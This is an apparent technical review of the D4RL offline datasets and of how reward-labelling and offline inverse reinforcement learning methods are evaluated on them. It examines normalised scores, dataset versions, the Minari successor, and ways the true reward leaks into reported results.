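# D4RL offline datasets in imitation and inverse reinforcement learning, and what reward-insensitivity means for learned rewards

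## Offline reward learning and the D4RL datasets

D4RL (Datasets for Deep Data-Driven Reinforcement Learning) is a public collection of recorded behaviour from simulated robots, mazes and vehicles. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) presented it as a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, which means learning how to act from a fixed set of recordings without further trial and error. Some researchers have since used it to test methods that infer a reward function, a rule that scores each action by how much it helps with the task, from observed behaviour. They replace the rewards in a D4RL file with their inferred rewards, train a policy on the altered file and report how well that policy does in the simulator.

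A high score alone does not show that the inferred reward is right, or even nearly right. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that on many benchmark datasets a policy does well even when every reward in its training data is zero or has the wrong sign. Judging such a test therefore requires knowing what the datasets contain, how researchers compute the score, and what the benchmark's designers intended.

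### The learning problems

The standard model of a task in reinforcement learning (RL) is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $R(s_t,a_t)$, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In D4RL's Hopper task, for example, the robot is a flat, one-legged figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, according to the documentation of Gym, the software library that supplies it. Its state is a list of eleven numbers (positions, angles and velocities), and an action is three torques, one for each joint.

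A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the total reward it can expect to collect:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The aim of RL is to find the policy with the highest return. For published D4RL scores, researchers add up the rewards of an episode (one run from start to finish) without discounting.

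In online RL the agent tries actions in the environment, observes the results and improves. In offline RL the algorithm has only a fixed dataset of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the data is called the behaviour policy. The data contain no evidence about actions the behaviour policy never took, and an algorithm that overrates those actions will produce a policy that chooses them. Offline RL algorithms therefore use some form of pessimism, either assigning low values to actions the data do not cover or keeping the learned policy close to the data.

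Imitation learning trains an agent to reproduce demonstrated behaviour. Its simplest method, behavioural cloning (BC), uses supervised learning to predict the dataset's action from the state, without using a reward. Other offline imitation learning methods, which also learn from fixed data, may construct a reward in the process.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that explains a demonstrator's behaviour. Many rewards fit any given behaviour, so an inferred reward needs an external check. For instance, if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. On D4RL, researchers usually check an inferred reward by training a policy on it and then evaluating that policy with the simulator's true reward.

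### What the designers wanted to test

Before D4RL, most offline RL papers used data recorded while training online agents. Fu and colleagues considered this a poor substitute for real data, and they cite earlier work in which such datasets failed to distinguish simple baselines from newer algorithms. They wanted data closer to what real applications produce, but they kept every task in simulation because only a simulator lets any research group run a new policy and measure its return accurately.

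Fu and colleagues looked for undirected data, in which the recorded agent was doing something other than the test task. If a dataset has trajectories from A to B and from B to C, but none from A to C, a good offline algorithm should combine the pieces into a route from A to C, which they call stitching. They also included narrow data, such as demonstrations by one person or one fixed controller, which can make value estimates diverge. Other tasks were chosen for their sparse rewards. If the only reward comes at the goal, the algorithm has to work out which earlier steps led to it, and a fixed dataset separates that problem from exploration. Several datasets also come from people or hand-written controllers whose behaviour a standard policy network may not be able to represent.

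AIhub's *D4RL building better benchmarks for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) explains that expert demonstrations are tedious to collect in fields such as robotics, and that RL can use a much wider range of data than imitation can because a reward tells an algorithm how to improve a policy. D4RL was built on that assumption and does not address where the reward comes from. The original experiments ran a set of offline algorithms, with BC as one baseline and the true rewards unchanged. A benchmark for reward learning would need datasets on which a bad reward produces a bad policy, and nobody chose the D4RL tasks for that property.

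### Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d

The best-known part of D4RL is Gym-MuJoCo, three robots that move in a vertical plane inside the MuJoCo physics simulator. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner with a long horizontal body. The reward at each step for Hopper is

$$r_t = 1 + \frac{x_{t+1}-x_t}{\Delta t} - 0.001\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2$$

and for HalfCheetah it is

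$$r_t = \frac{x_{t+1}-x_t}{\Delta t} - 0.1\,\lVert a_t\rVert^2$$

Here $x$ is the robot's horizontal position and $\Delta t$ is the duration of a step, so the fraction is forward speed. The last term is a small penalty for effort. Walker2d uses the same formula as Hopper.

The constant 1 in Hopper's reward is a bonus for every step in which the robot remains upright. This bonus matters because Hopper and Walker2d episodes end early when the robot falls. The simulator stops a Hopper episode when the torso drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, and a Walker2d episode when the torso's height leaves the range from 0.8 to 2.0 or its tilt exceeds 1 radian. HalfCheetah episodes always run to the time limit, even if the robot is on its back. The limit is 1,000 steps for all three robots, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination* (2021).

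D4RL files use separate flags for the two kinds of episode ending. According to the Farama Foundation's README for the collection, "terminals" marks an episode that ended through a condition such as falling over, and "timeouts" marks one that reached the maximum length. A learner that confuses the two will misjudge the value of the last states, because the agent would have received more reward after a timeout, had the recording continued, but not after a fall.

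For each robot Fu and colleagues produced several datasets of different quality, mostly with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an online RL algorithm:

- *Random*: a million steps from a policy network with random initial weights.
- *Medium*: a million steps from one partially trained policy, whose SAC training they stopped early.
- *Medium-replay*: everything the agent had stored while it trained up to the medium level, so a mixture of bad and middling behaviour. In the original release this came to 200,920 transitions for Hopper and about 101,000 for each of the other two robots.
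- *Medium-expert*: two million steps, half from expert demonstrations and half from weaker behaviour.
- *Expert*: a set that the D4RL paper lists but barely describes. DI-engine's *D4RL (MuJoCo)*, the documentation of an RL software library, explains that a SAC policy trained to expert level supplied a million steps.

The Hopper datasets differ widely in episode length. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 1,028 episodes for the current version of the expert data and 2,187 for medium. Each has about a million transitions, so the expert hops for about 970 steps on average and the medium policy for about 460 before it falls. The random data, in the preceding version, contain 45,265 episodes averaging about 22 steps. HalfCheetah does not show this pattern. Its original medium-replay set of 101,000 transitions consists of 101 full-length episodes.

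### The other domains

Six further domains cover navigation, manipulation and traffic.

| Domain | Source of the behaviour | Transitions per dataset | Meaning of a score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym-MuJoCo | SAC policies, untrained to expert | about 100,000 to 2 million | return of an online SAC agent |
| Maze2D | route planner with a feedback controller | 1, 2 or 4 million | return of that controller |
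| AntMaze | trained walking policy that follows a planner's waypoints | 1 million | estimated maximum |
| Adroit | people, imitators of them, and RL experts | 5,000 to 11,310 (human); 500,000 or 1 million (others) | return of a BC policy after RL fine-tuning |
| FrankaKitchen | human demonstrations | 3,680 or 136,950 | estimated maximum |
| Flow | a model of human driving, or random accelerations | 1 million | return of a hand-designed controller |
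| CARLA | hand-designed driving controllers | 100,000 (lane) or 2 million (town) | estimated maximum |

In Maze2D, a ball has to reach a fixed goal, but the dataset records it moving between random goals, so the learner must stitch together parts of different trajectories. AntMaze uses the same mazes but replaces the ball with a four-legged robot with eight joints, and gives a reward of 1 only when the robot reaches the goal.

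Adroit is a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom that hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball. Its "human" files have 25 demonstrations per task, and its "cloned" files mix those demonstrations with recordings of a policy trained to imitate them. In Flow, the task is to control automated vehicles so that traffic keeps moving through a ring road or a merge. CARLA is a driving simulator in which the learner's only input is 48-by-48-pixel camera images from the driver's position.

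In FrankaKitchen, a robot arm must bring several kitchen objects into a target arrangement. Published descriptions of two of its three datasets conflict. In the "complete" dataset, the arm performs all the desired subtasks in order. Fu and colleagues write that part of the "partial" dataset solves the whole task and that no trajectory in "mixed" does. The paper on Minari, D4RL's successor, describes the reverse, with "mixed" completing all four subtasks and "partial" never doing so. Researchers whose argument depends on whether the data contain a full solution can check by counting completed tasks in the file itself.

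### The normalised score

Raw returns are hard to compare across tasks, so D4RL converts them to a common scale:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100\times\frac{\text{return}-\text{random return}}{\text{expert return}-\text{random return}}$$

An agent that picks actions uniformly at random scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100. For Hopper the two reference returns are −20.27 and 3,234.3, for HalfCheetah −280.18 and 12,135.0, and for Walker2d 1.63 and 4,592.3. In the original experiments BC on Hopper's medium data had an average return of 923.5. Its score is therefore

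$$100\times\frac{923.5+20.27}{3234.3+20.27}\approx 29.0$$

All datasets for a given robot share the same reference values, so the scores of policies trained on Hopper's random data and on its expert data are on the same scale. These values have also stayed constant over the years. *SR-Reward* (2025), which learns a reward from demonstrations, and *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both use them. *SR-Reward* leaves out the factor of 100, so its score of 0.29 would be 29 in other papers.

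Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100. Policies worse than random score below 0, and BC scored 111.9 on Hopper's medium-expert data. What 100 means also varies by environment, as the table shows. In AntMaze, the score is the percentage of episodes in which the robot reaches the goal. In Maze2D, a score of 100 means only that the policy matches a hand-written controller.

Hopper's reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, so a policy that stands still for 1,000 steps with almost no effort gets a return of about 1,000. Its normalised score is 31, slightly above BC's in the example. Doing the same on Walker2d scores about 22. HalfCheetah has no such bonus, so a motionless robot has a return of zero and scores 2. A policy can therefore score in the thirties on Hopper by learning only to stay upright, but it has to run to score that high on HalfCheetah.

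### Tuning tasks and evaluation tasks

Offline RL algorithms have many settings, and results depend heavily on them. Earlier papers chose the settings by running candidate policies in the simulator, which would be expensive with a real robot or patient. Fu and colleagues therefore designated some tasks for tuning and others for evaluation. Researchers may tune on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but should report final performance on Hopper and Ant without further tuning. In Adroit, the pen and door tasks are for tuning and the hammer and relocate tasks are for evaluation. Each maze has a separate evaluation version. Ant, a four-legged walker, appears in their list of tasks but not in their table of dataset sizes. The list omits FrankaKitchen, Flow and CARLA.

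Under this protocol, HalfCheetah and Walker2d results are tuning results, however a paper labels them. The split between tuning and evaluation tasks matters even more when the reward is supposed to be hidden. A researcher who chooses a reward-learning method's settings by simulator score has used the true reward, and this may have improved the final policy.

### Versions, and the move to Minari

Names such as "hopper-medium-v2" end in a version number, which should be reported with any result because the data differ between versions. According to the Farama Foundation's README, the v2 locomotion datasets, added in December 2020, "fixed Hopper's performance" along with some stored position and velocity fields. In TensorFlow's catalogue, Hopper's medium dataset has 3,064 episodes in v0, 6,328 in v1 and 2,187 in v2. At a million transitions each, the average episode lasts about 330 steps in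 v0, 160 in v1 and 460 in v2, so the three versions record noticeably different policies. The way the medium-expert set was put together also seems to have changed. In v2 it has 3,214 episodes, almost exactly the medium and expert sets combined, but in v0 it has 2,277, fewer than the medium set alone.

D4RL scores depend on the dataset version. The software library *d3rlpy* (2021) reports 95.9 on hopper-medium-v0 for TD3+BC, an offline RL algorithm that adds a cloning term to keep its policy near the data. If a new method scores 70 on hopper-medium-v2, that doesn't show it is worse than TD3+BC, because the two datasets differ. Version changes can be smaller in other domains. *Value Memory Graph* (2022) notes that the versions of the AntMaze, FrankaKitchen and Adroit data contain identical transitions and that newer ones fix details such as wrong termination steps. These fixes can still affect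 a learner that relies on the termination flags.

D4RL will receive no further updates, according to the copy of its README kept by Ecosyste.ms, which directs users to Minari. Minari is a dataset library from the Farama Foundation, the non-profit that also maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium. The foundation's *Announcing Minari* set out the plan to deprecate D4RL in 2023, and its *Release Notes* (2026) date Minari's latest version, 0.6.0, to 13 November 2026.

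*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026) describes 338 datasets on the Hugging Face Hub, a public site for sharing models and data. Each dataset can store the environment specification, random seeds and software versions needed to regenerate it. The old D4RL files lack this information and depend on unmaintained versions of Gym and MuJoCo's Python interface.

Thirty-one of the 338 datasets form a regenerated D4RL, which follows the original procedures but is not an identical copy. On AntMaze's medium-play data, BC never reached the goal in the 2020 experiments, but it succeeds in 36.7% of episodes on the regenerated version. Some of that difference may come from the software and the evaluation, since Younis and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each training run, which they admit is optimistic. But they also point to a new maze implementation and new planner recordings,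 and they warn against comparing the new results with older AntMaze numbers.

The regenerated group on the Farama Foundation's *D4RL* page includes the mazes, the four Adroit tasks, the kitchen and a small grid world. It omits Flow, CARLA and the three locomotion robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The robots are in a separate Minari collection, with new data at three skill levels (simple, medium and expert). The new experts are stronger than D4RL's, with 1.34 times the return on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d, and Younis and colleagues set a score of 100 at the new experts' level.

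The names are still easy to confuse. BC scores 94.5 on Minari's "hopper/medium-v0" but 29.0 on D4RL's "hopper-medium-v0". A score reported only for "Hopper medium" could come from either of these datasets, or from D4RL's v1 or v2, and a reader cannot interpret it without knowing which.

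## Setting up an imitation or reward-labelling test on D4RL

A reward-labelling test replaces the rewards in a D4RL file, usually with ones computed by comparing each transition with one or a few demonstrations. Dong, Omori and Ross (2026), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, ran such a test on 23 datasets with a single demonstration each. They took most of their settings from earlier papers, so their experiment is a convenient guide to usual practice.

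### From a file to a score

Dong and colleagues use the trajectory with the highest true return in the file as the expert demonstration. Then they delete the true rewards from every transition and compute a label $\hat r$ for each one. The demonstration's transitions stay in the training data.

Offline RL algorithms are sensitive to the scale of rewards, so the next step rescales the labels:

$$r=\frac{1000}{G_{\max}-G_{\min}}\,\alpha e^{\beta\hat r}+b$$

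Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the height and sharpness of the exponential, and $G_{\max}$ and $G_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest sums of $\alpha e^{\beta\hat r}$ over a single trajectory in the file. The constant $b$ is 0 for locomotion and Adroit, and −2 for AntMaze.

Dong and colleagues describe this step as a way to stabilise training, but on Hopper and Walker2d it also supplies information about the task. An exponential is always positive, so with $b=0$ a robot earns reward at every step until it falls. With a constant label of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that stays up indefinitely collects $1/(1-0.99)=100$, while one that falls after 50 steps collects about 39.5. The rescaling in effect restores the true reward's bonus for staying upright, whatever the labels measure.

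The downstream learner, which trains a policy on the relabelled file, is usually implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline RL algorithm that never evaluates actions missing from the data. It learns $Q(s,a)$, the return expected after action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$, a slightly optimistic value for the state:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma V(s'),\qquad \min_V\ \mathbb{E}\big[w\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\big]$$

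The weight $w$ is 0.7 when $Q$ exceeds $V$ and 0.3 otherwise (0.9 and 0.1 in AntMaze), so the better actions in the data have more influence on $V$. The policy is then trained to maximise $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda(Q-V)}\log\pi(a\mid s)]$, which is BC with extra weight on actions estimated to be better than usual. Dong and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 3 for locomotion.

If every reward is zero, $Q$ and $V$ are zero too, all the weights equal 1 and IQL becomes BC. On HalfCheetah, where episodes never end early, any constant reward has the same effect. BC's score is therefore a fair estimate of IQL's score with zero rewards on any dataset, and with constant rewards on HalfCheetah. On Hopper and Walker2d, a positive constant reward favours staying upright, so IQL has to be run to get its score.

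Dong and colleagues train for a million steps, repeat each run with ten random seeds, and average the normalised scores of the last four evaluations.

### Labels that separate expert data from the rest

The simplest reward label is 1 for transitions in the demonstration and 0 for all others. SQIL, an online imitation method, uses this label, and Smith and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to fixed datasets. The value of a state is then the discounted number of future steps spent on the demonstration, so the learner prefers actions that lead towards the demonstration.

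UDS (Yu and colleagues, 2022) keeps the demonstration's true rewards and gives all other data the minimum reward, or zero as Dong and colleagues describe it. A full-length Hopper episode at the reference expert's return averages about 3.2 reward per step, so the UDS labels there are close to an indicator multiplied by three. Under both rules, an excellent trajectory outside the demonstration gets the same label as a terrible one.

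ORIL, from Zolna and colleagues (2020), replaces the indicator with a trained classifier, or discriminator, $d(s,a)$. A plain discriminator learns to output 1 on demonstrations and 0 on other data. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, give its ideal output:

$$d^*(s,a)=\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)+d_U(s,a)}$$

where $d_E$ and $d_U$ are the frequencies of the pair in the expert data and in the other data. ORIL uses the discriminator's output as the reward. The unlabelled data contain good behaviour as well as bad, however, and in the D4RL test they contain the demonstration itself, so a plain classifier would learn to punish some of the right actions. ORIL deals with this through positive-unlabelled learning, which treats the unlabelled data as a mixture of both kinds.

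Another difficulty is that one demonstration supplies only about a thousand transitions against a million others, and Yoon and Seo warn that such an imbalance biases the discriminator's decision boundary. They use the discriminator's output $d$ to weight each example in BC by $d/(1-d)$, so their method needs no reward labels or RL.

Published ORIL scores vary so widely that a paper that reports beating ORIL may have beaten only one particular implementation. The scores Dong and colleagues collected from earlier papers total 433.6 over the nine locomotion datasets, including 11.6 on Walker2d medium-expert. *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) copies its ORIL scores from a different paper, which paired ORIL with IQL. Those scores total 588.5, including 110.6 on Walker2d medium-expert.

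### Labels that measure closeness to a demonstration

The simplest distance label that Dong and colleagues tried is the negative distance from a state to the nearest state in the demonstration:

$$\hat r(s)=-\min_j c(s,s^e_j)$$

Here $s^e_j$ is the demonstration's $j$-th state and $c$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers.

Luo and colleagues' optimal transport reward (OTR, 2023) compares whole trajectories. Imagine that each of the $T$ states in a trajectory carries $1/T$ of a pile of sand, and that each of the demonstration's $T_e$ states must receive $1/T_e$ of it. OTR finds the cheapest way to move the sand:

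$$\mu^*=\arg\min_{\mu}\sum_{i,j}\mu_{ij}\,c(s_i,s^e_j)-\varepsilon H(\mu),\qquad \hat r(s_i)=-\sum_j\mu^*_{ij}\,c(s_i,s^e_j)$$

The entropy term $H$ smooths the plan. Because every demonstrated state must receive its share, a robot that stays near a single demonstrated pose is still penalised for its distance from all the others.

OTR ignores the order of states, so a trajectory played backwards would get the same label for each state. A state's label also depends on the rest of its trajectory, so identical transitions in two trajectories can get different rewards. OTR's labels are therefore not an MDP reward function $R(s,a)$, which makes it hard to say what it would mean for them to match the true reward.

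TemporalOT, a variant, matches each state only to demonstrated states from about the same time, and compares short runs of states instead of single ones. Dong and colleagues also built segment matching, a version that needs less computation. It cuts the demonstration into as many consecutive pieces as the trajectory has steps and compares step $t$ only with piece $t$.

Chaudhary and Behera (2025), in *From Novelty to Imitation*, measure closeness with two neural networks. Both take a state and its successor as input. The target network $f$ keeps its random initial weights, and the predictor $g$ learns to copy $f$'s output on the demonstration. The label is

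$$\hat r(s,s')=-\lVert f(s,s')-g(s,s')\rVert^2$$

The predictor should copy well on transitions like those it has seen and badly on novel ones, so novel transitions get lower rewards. The method needs no expert actions, and labelling a dataset adds less than a minute. IQL scores a total of 733.2 on the nine locomotion datasets with these rewards, compared with 692.4 with the true reward.

The supporting theorem is weak. It assumes that the prediction error is higher on some set of non-expert transitions, then concludes that the error is higher on average over the whole dataset. The proof assumes that the average error over all non-expert transitions is at least as large as on that set, which may be false if the error is small on the other non-expert transitions.

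For Adroit, Chaudhary and Behera list only 10 training iterations for the predictor, with a learning rate of 0.0003. If each iteration is one update, as in their pseudo-code, the predictor is still close to its random initialization after training, and the labels may consist largely of the mismatch between two random networks. The method still scores 165.9 in total on Adroit, against 118.1 for the true reward. A run with an untrained predictor would show whether the demonstration contributes anything, but they do not report one.

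### Labels from visit frequency and from written code

*SR-Reward* uses successor representations, which describe a state by what tends to follow it. A network learns

$$M(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big]$$

for the demonstrator's behaviour, where $\phi$ joins an encoded state to the action. The reward is the length of this vector, $\lVert M(s,a)\rVert_2$. According to *SR-Reward*, it represents how often the expert visited the pair.

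An exact solution would not count visits in that way. The encoder produces non-negative features that sum to 1 for every state, so in a long episode the state part of $M$ sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$ however rare the state is, and its length depends on how repetitive the future is. The labels seem to distinguish demonstrated behaviour mainly because of an extra training term, negative sampling. This term adds noise to demonstrated states and actions and trains the network to give the noisy versions lower rewards, scaled by a factor that shrinks with distance from the originals. Without this term, noisy trajectories in Adroit's relocate task received nearly the same reward as clean ones.

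Here the downstream learner trains on the demonstrations plus the noisy copies, and BC already does well on such data, averaging 95.1 on the eight D4RL tasks. With two offline RL algorithms, the learned reward averages 96.2 and 98.7, and the true reward averages 96.7 and 90.8, respectively. The learned reward does help on harder manipulation tasks outside D4RL, raising the score from 20.3 to 51.6 on a tap-turning task, although those datasets contain no true reward to compare with.

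PROF asks a language model, GPT-4o, to write the reward function as Python code. The prompt describes the task's objective and explains every observation and action. The model writes five candidates, and PROF ranks them by a dominance score:

$$S=\tfrac12\Big(\Pr_{\text{dataset}}[R(\tau)\le\lambda]+\Pr_{\text{noisy}}[R(\tau)<\lambda]\Big)$$

$R(\tau)$ is a trajectory's return under the candidate reward. The threshold $\lambda$ is the demonstration's return plus a tolerance of 1%. The first term is the share of trajectories in the file that stay within the threshold, and the second is the share of 10,000 noisy copies of the demonstration that fall below it. The language model then compares the best and worst candidates, writes a criticism and revises the best one.

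A reward of 1 for every step gets a perfect score on this test. A demonstration of 1,000 steps has a return of 1,000 and a threshold of 1,010. No locomotion trajectory is longer than 1,000 steps, and every noisy copy has a return of exactly 1,000, so $S=1$. The ranking can filter out perverse code but cannot distinguish a correct reward from a constant one. Sun and colleagues also found that further rounds of revision eventually lowered the policy's score, and they mention reward hacking as a possible cause.

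PROF's labels contain information beyond resemblance to the demonstration. On HalfCheetah's medium data, where the best trajectory scores 45.0, TD3+BC reaches 54.3 with PROF's reward and 48.0 with the true one. But much of that information comes from the written task description, and GPT-4o's training data may also have included Gym's public reward formulas. PROF's total of 724.8 on locomotion is therefore poor evidence that anyone can infer a reward from behaviour alone.

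### Matching the expert without labels

Some methods look for a policy whose occupancy matches the expert's, without writing rewards into the dataset file. A policy's occupancy $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair, and $d^E(s,a)$ is the expert's. Minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $d^\pi$ to $d^E$, a standard measure of mismatch, is equivalent to maximising return under the reward $\log\big(d^E(s,a)/d^\pi(s,a)\big)$. This reward changes whenever the policy does, so it can't be computed once and stored.

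ValueDICE, from Kostrikov and colleagues (2020), avoids estimating the ratio. It expresses it through a function $\nu$, as the difference $\nu(s,a)-\gamma\nu(s',a')$ between successive steps. Over a whole trajectory the differences cancel, leaving only the value at the start:

$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\ \log\mathbb{E}_{d^E}\big[e^{\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\nu(s',a')}\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu(s_0,a_0)\big]$$

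The objective needs only expert transitions and starting states. DemoDICE adds a large set of imperfect demonstrations and a penalty for deviating from them, and its last step is weighted BC. SMODICE matches only states, so it doesn't need expert actions. Methods that model the expert as optimising an unknown reward are a separate family.

In the table Dong and colleagues compiled, SMODICE with one demonstration totals 541.5 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 453.6 for BC. Most of its advantage comes from medium-expert data, and on the three medium datasets it is within five points of BC. SQIL totals 367.0, so the expert-or-not indicator did worse there than no reward. The table doesn't include ValueDICE or DemoDICE.

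### Removing the ingredients one at a time

Dong and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a distance label matter. They compared OTR and TemporalOT with two simpler rules of their own, using the same IQL settings for all four. The BC figures are from an earlier paper.

| Dataset | BC | True reward | OTR | TemporalOT | Segment matching | Nearest state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 29.8 | 94.7 | 65.6 | 77.0 | 87.7 | 87.0 |
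| Hopper medium | 53.5 | 63.5 | 73.7 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 72.4 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 52.3 | 103.7 | 105.5 | 104.5 | 107.9 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 35.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 | 43.2 | 41.0 | 42.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.4 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 43.2 | 45.0 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 56.0 | 91.2 | 88.5 | 89.5 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 21.8 | 73.8 | 53.9 | 69.7 | 70.9 | 70.8 |
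| Walker2d medium | 63.2 | 80.6 | 79.6 | 79.8 | 80.2 | 79.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 99.0 | 111.1 | 109.9 | 110.2 | 110.3 | 110.9 |
| Locomotion, total of 9 | 453.6 | 709.1 | 661.6 | 695.3 | 708.7 | 679.3 |
| Adroit, total of 8 | 128.8 | 147.9 | 137.1 | 139.9 | 133.7 | 129.0 |
| AntMaze, total of 6 | 103.3 | 390.3 | 385.2 | 382.7 | 383.9 | 403.9 |

Reward labelling works about as well without the transport calculation. Nearest-state labels, which use neither transport nor time, have a higher total score than OTR on locomotion and AntMaze. Segment matching, which uses time but not transport, scores almost the same as the true reward on locomotion. Adroit is less informative because every method scores below 4 on its door, hammer and relocate datasets, even with the true reward, and BC scores slightly higher than the true reward on the human pen data.

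The choice of distance is not decisive either. When Dong and colleagues replace cosine distance with Euclidean distance, five of their eight totals for locomotion and AntMaze rise, although they write that scores generally fall. OTR's score on Hopper's medium-replay data rises from 65.6 to 95.0.

All of these comparisons keep closeness to the demonstration. Ideally, an experiment on the minimal ingredients would also have removed it, using a constant label with the same rescaling.

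The labels and the true reward do give different results when the downstream learner changes. With ReBRAC, a stronger offline algorithm, each of the four labels gives a locomotion total between 752 and 759, while the true reward gives 796. Most of the gap is on HalfCheetah. On its medium data, the true reward reaches 65.6, about 20 points above the best trajectory in the file, while the labels reach 44.5 to 50.8. A distance label rewards similarity to the demonstrator, so it gives the learner no incentive to run faster. This weakness doesn't show with IQL, which scores only 47.5 on the same data even with the true reward.

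AntMaze changes in the same way. ReBRAC's six scores total 461 with the true reward but only 330 with OTR and 356 with segment matching, although these figures are from three seeds. Labels that look as good as the true reward with IQL can therefore look much worse with another learner.

More demonstrations don't always help. Dong and colleagues tested 1, 5, 10 and 20 demonstrations, and the scores of OTR and the nearest-state rule declined as the number grew, while those of the two time-aware rules did not. They suggest that a state can be close to several demonstrations at different stages of the task, which makes its label ambiguous.

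They also tested the labels online, on nine robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, where the agent had to gather its own data. Segment matching beat OTR on all nine. The nearest-state label, which had matched the true reward on AntMaze's fixed data, produced no successes on any task. The tasks and the learner differ from those in the D4RL test, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

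To explain the offline result, Dong and colleagues offer a theorem that bounds how much a policy trained on OTR labels can outperform one trained on nearest-state labels. The bound is small when the two sets of labels mostly agree. Performance here is return under the average OTR label, so the theorem compares how closely the two policies resemble the demonstration and has no bearing on the true reward.

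### How the true reward gets back in

Dong and colleagues, Chaudhary and Behera, and Sun and colleagues all choose the demonstration by its true return. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, this choice provides much of the information a reward would. Half the file is expert behaviour and half is weaker, and the best trajectory scores 92.8, so any label that measures closeness to it will favour the expert half. A demonstration picked at random would come from the weaker data about half the time, and the same label would then favour the weaker behaviour.

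In practice, demonstrations come from people who know the task, so it is reasonable to assume a good one. But the baseline in most of these tables is BC on the whole dataset, which isn't told which trajectories are good. Chaudhary and Behera include a fairer baseline, captioned "BC-10", which in this literature means BC on the best tenth of trajectories by true return. Its nine locomotion scores total 666.2, some 200 points more than ordinary BC and 67 fewer than their method. On the medium-expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, it scores slightly higher than their method. Selecting good trajectories, without any reward label, thus accounts for most of the improvement over BC.

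The true reward can also affect the results when researchers choose which policy to report. During each training run, *SR-Reward* evaluates the policy in the simulator every 10,000 steps, keeps the checkpoint with the highest mean return over 25 episodes, and then tests it on 50 new ones. Testing on new episodes keeps lucky scores from the first evaluation out of the reported result, but the choice among about 100 checkpoints still depends on the true reward.

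Tuning has the largest visible effect. For ReBRAC, Dong and colleagues tried 25 combinations of two settings for each label and dataset and reported the best result. Tuning raised segment matching's score on HalfCheetah's medium data from 2.4 with the default settings to 44.5, and its locomotion total from 680.4 to 758.9. Someone without access to the true reward could not have known which combination to use.

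| Work | Choice of demonstration | Other choices that favour a high true return | Zero- or constant-reward control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | highest true return | ReBRAC settings, for each label and dataset | none |
| Chaudhary and Behera | highest true return | rescaling and IQL settings, adjusted by type of task | none |
| *SR-Reward* | a set of D4RL demonstrations | checkpoint with the best simulator return | none in the main text |
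| Sun and colleagues | highest true return | rounds of revision, equal to the best-scoring number in their own comparison | none in the main text |

UDS is the closest these papers come to a control run, because almost all of its labels are identical. In Sun and colleagues' table, UDS with IQL scores within two points of BC on five of the nine locomotion datasets, as expected if IQL with nearly uniform rewards reduces to BC. Its total is 495.1, compared with 466.7 for BC and 692.4 for the true reward, so IQL can gain from good labels on these datasets. However, UDS gives unlabelled steps the minimum reward, while the exponential rescaling gives every step a positive reward. The UDS results therefore don't isolate how much of the gain on Hopper and Walker2d a positive constant reward would produce.

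## Offline inverse reinforcement learning on D4RL and its evidence for recovered rewards

Reward labellers such as OTR score a transition by its resemblance to a demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has the harder task of finding a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is close to optimal. To test a candidate reward, an IRL algorithm must find the behaviour that the reward favours and compare it with the demonstrations. Ordinary IRL does this by running RL in the environment as the reward changes. Offline IRL cannot interact with the environment, so most methods train a model of it on the dataset and run RL inside the model.

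This causes two problems. First, a policy trained in a learned model tends to drift into states where the model's predictions are too favourable. Second, the reward is a neural network fitted to a few demonstrations, so its output in unfamiliar states may be meaningless. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, call this second problem reward extrapolation error. Most offline IRL methods use pessimism to keep the policy near the data, which makes it hard to tell whether a good return comes from the reward or from the pessimism.

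### A reward that makes the expert's actions likely

In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024) treat offline IRL as maximum-likelihood estimation. Their method, Offline ML-IRL, looks for the reward whose optimal policy makes the expert's recorded actions most likely. It learns a model of the environment from a large transition dataset, such as a D4RL file with its rewards removed, and learns the reward from a few expert trajectories.

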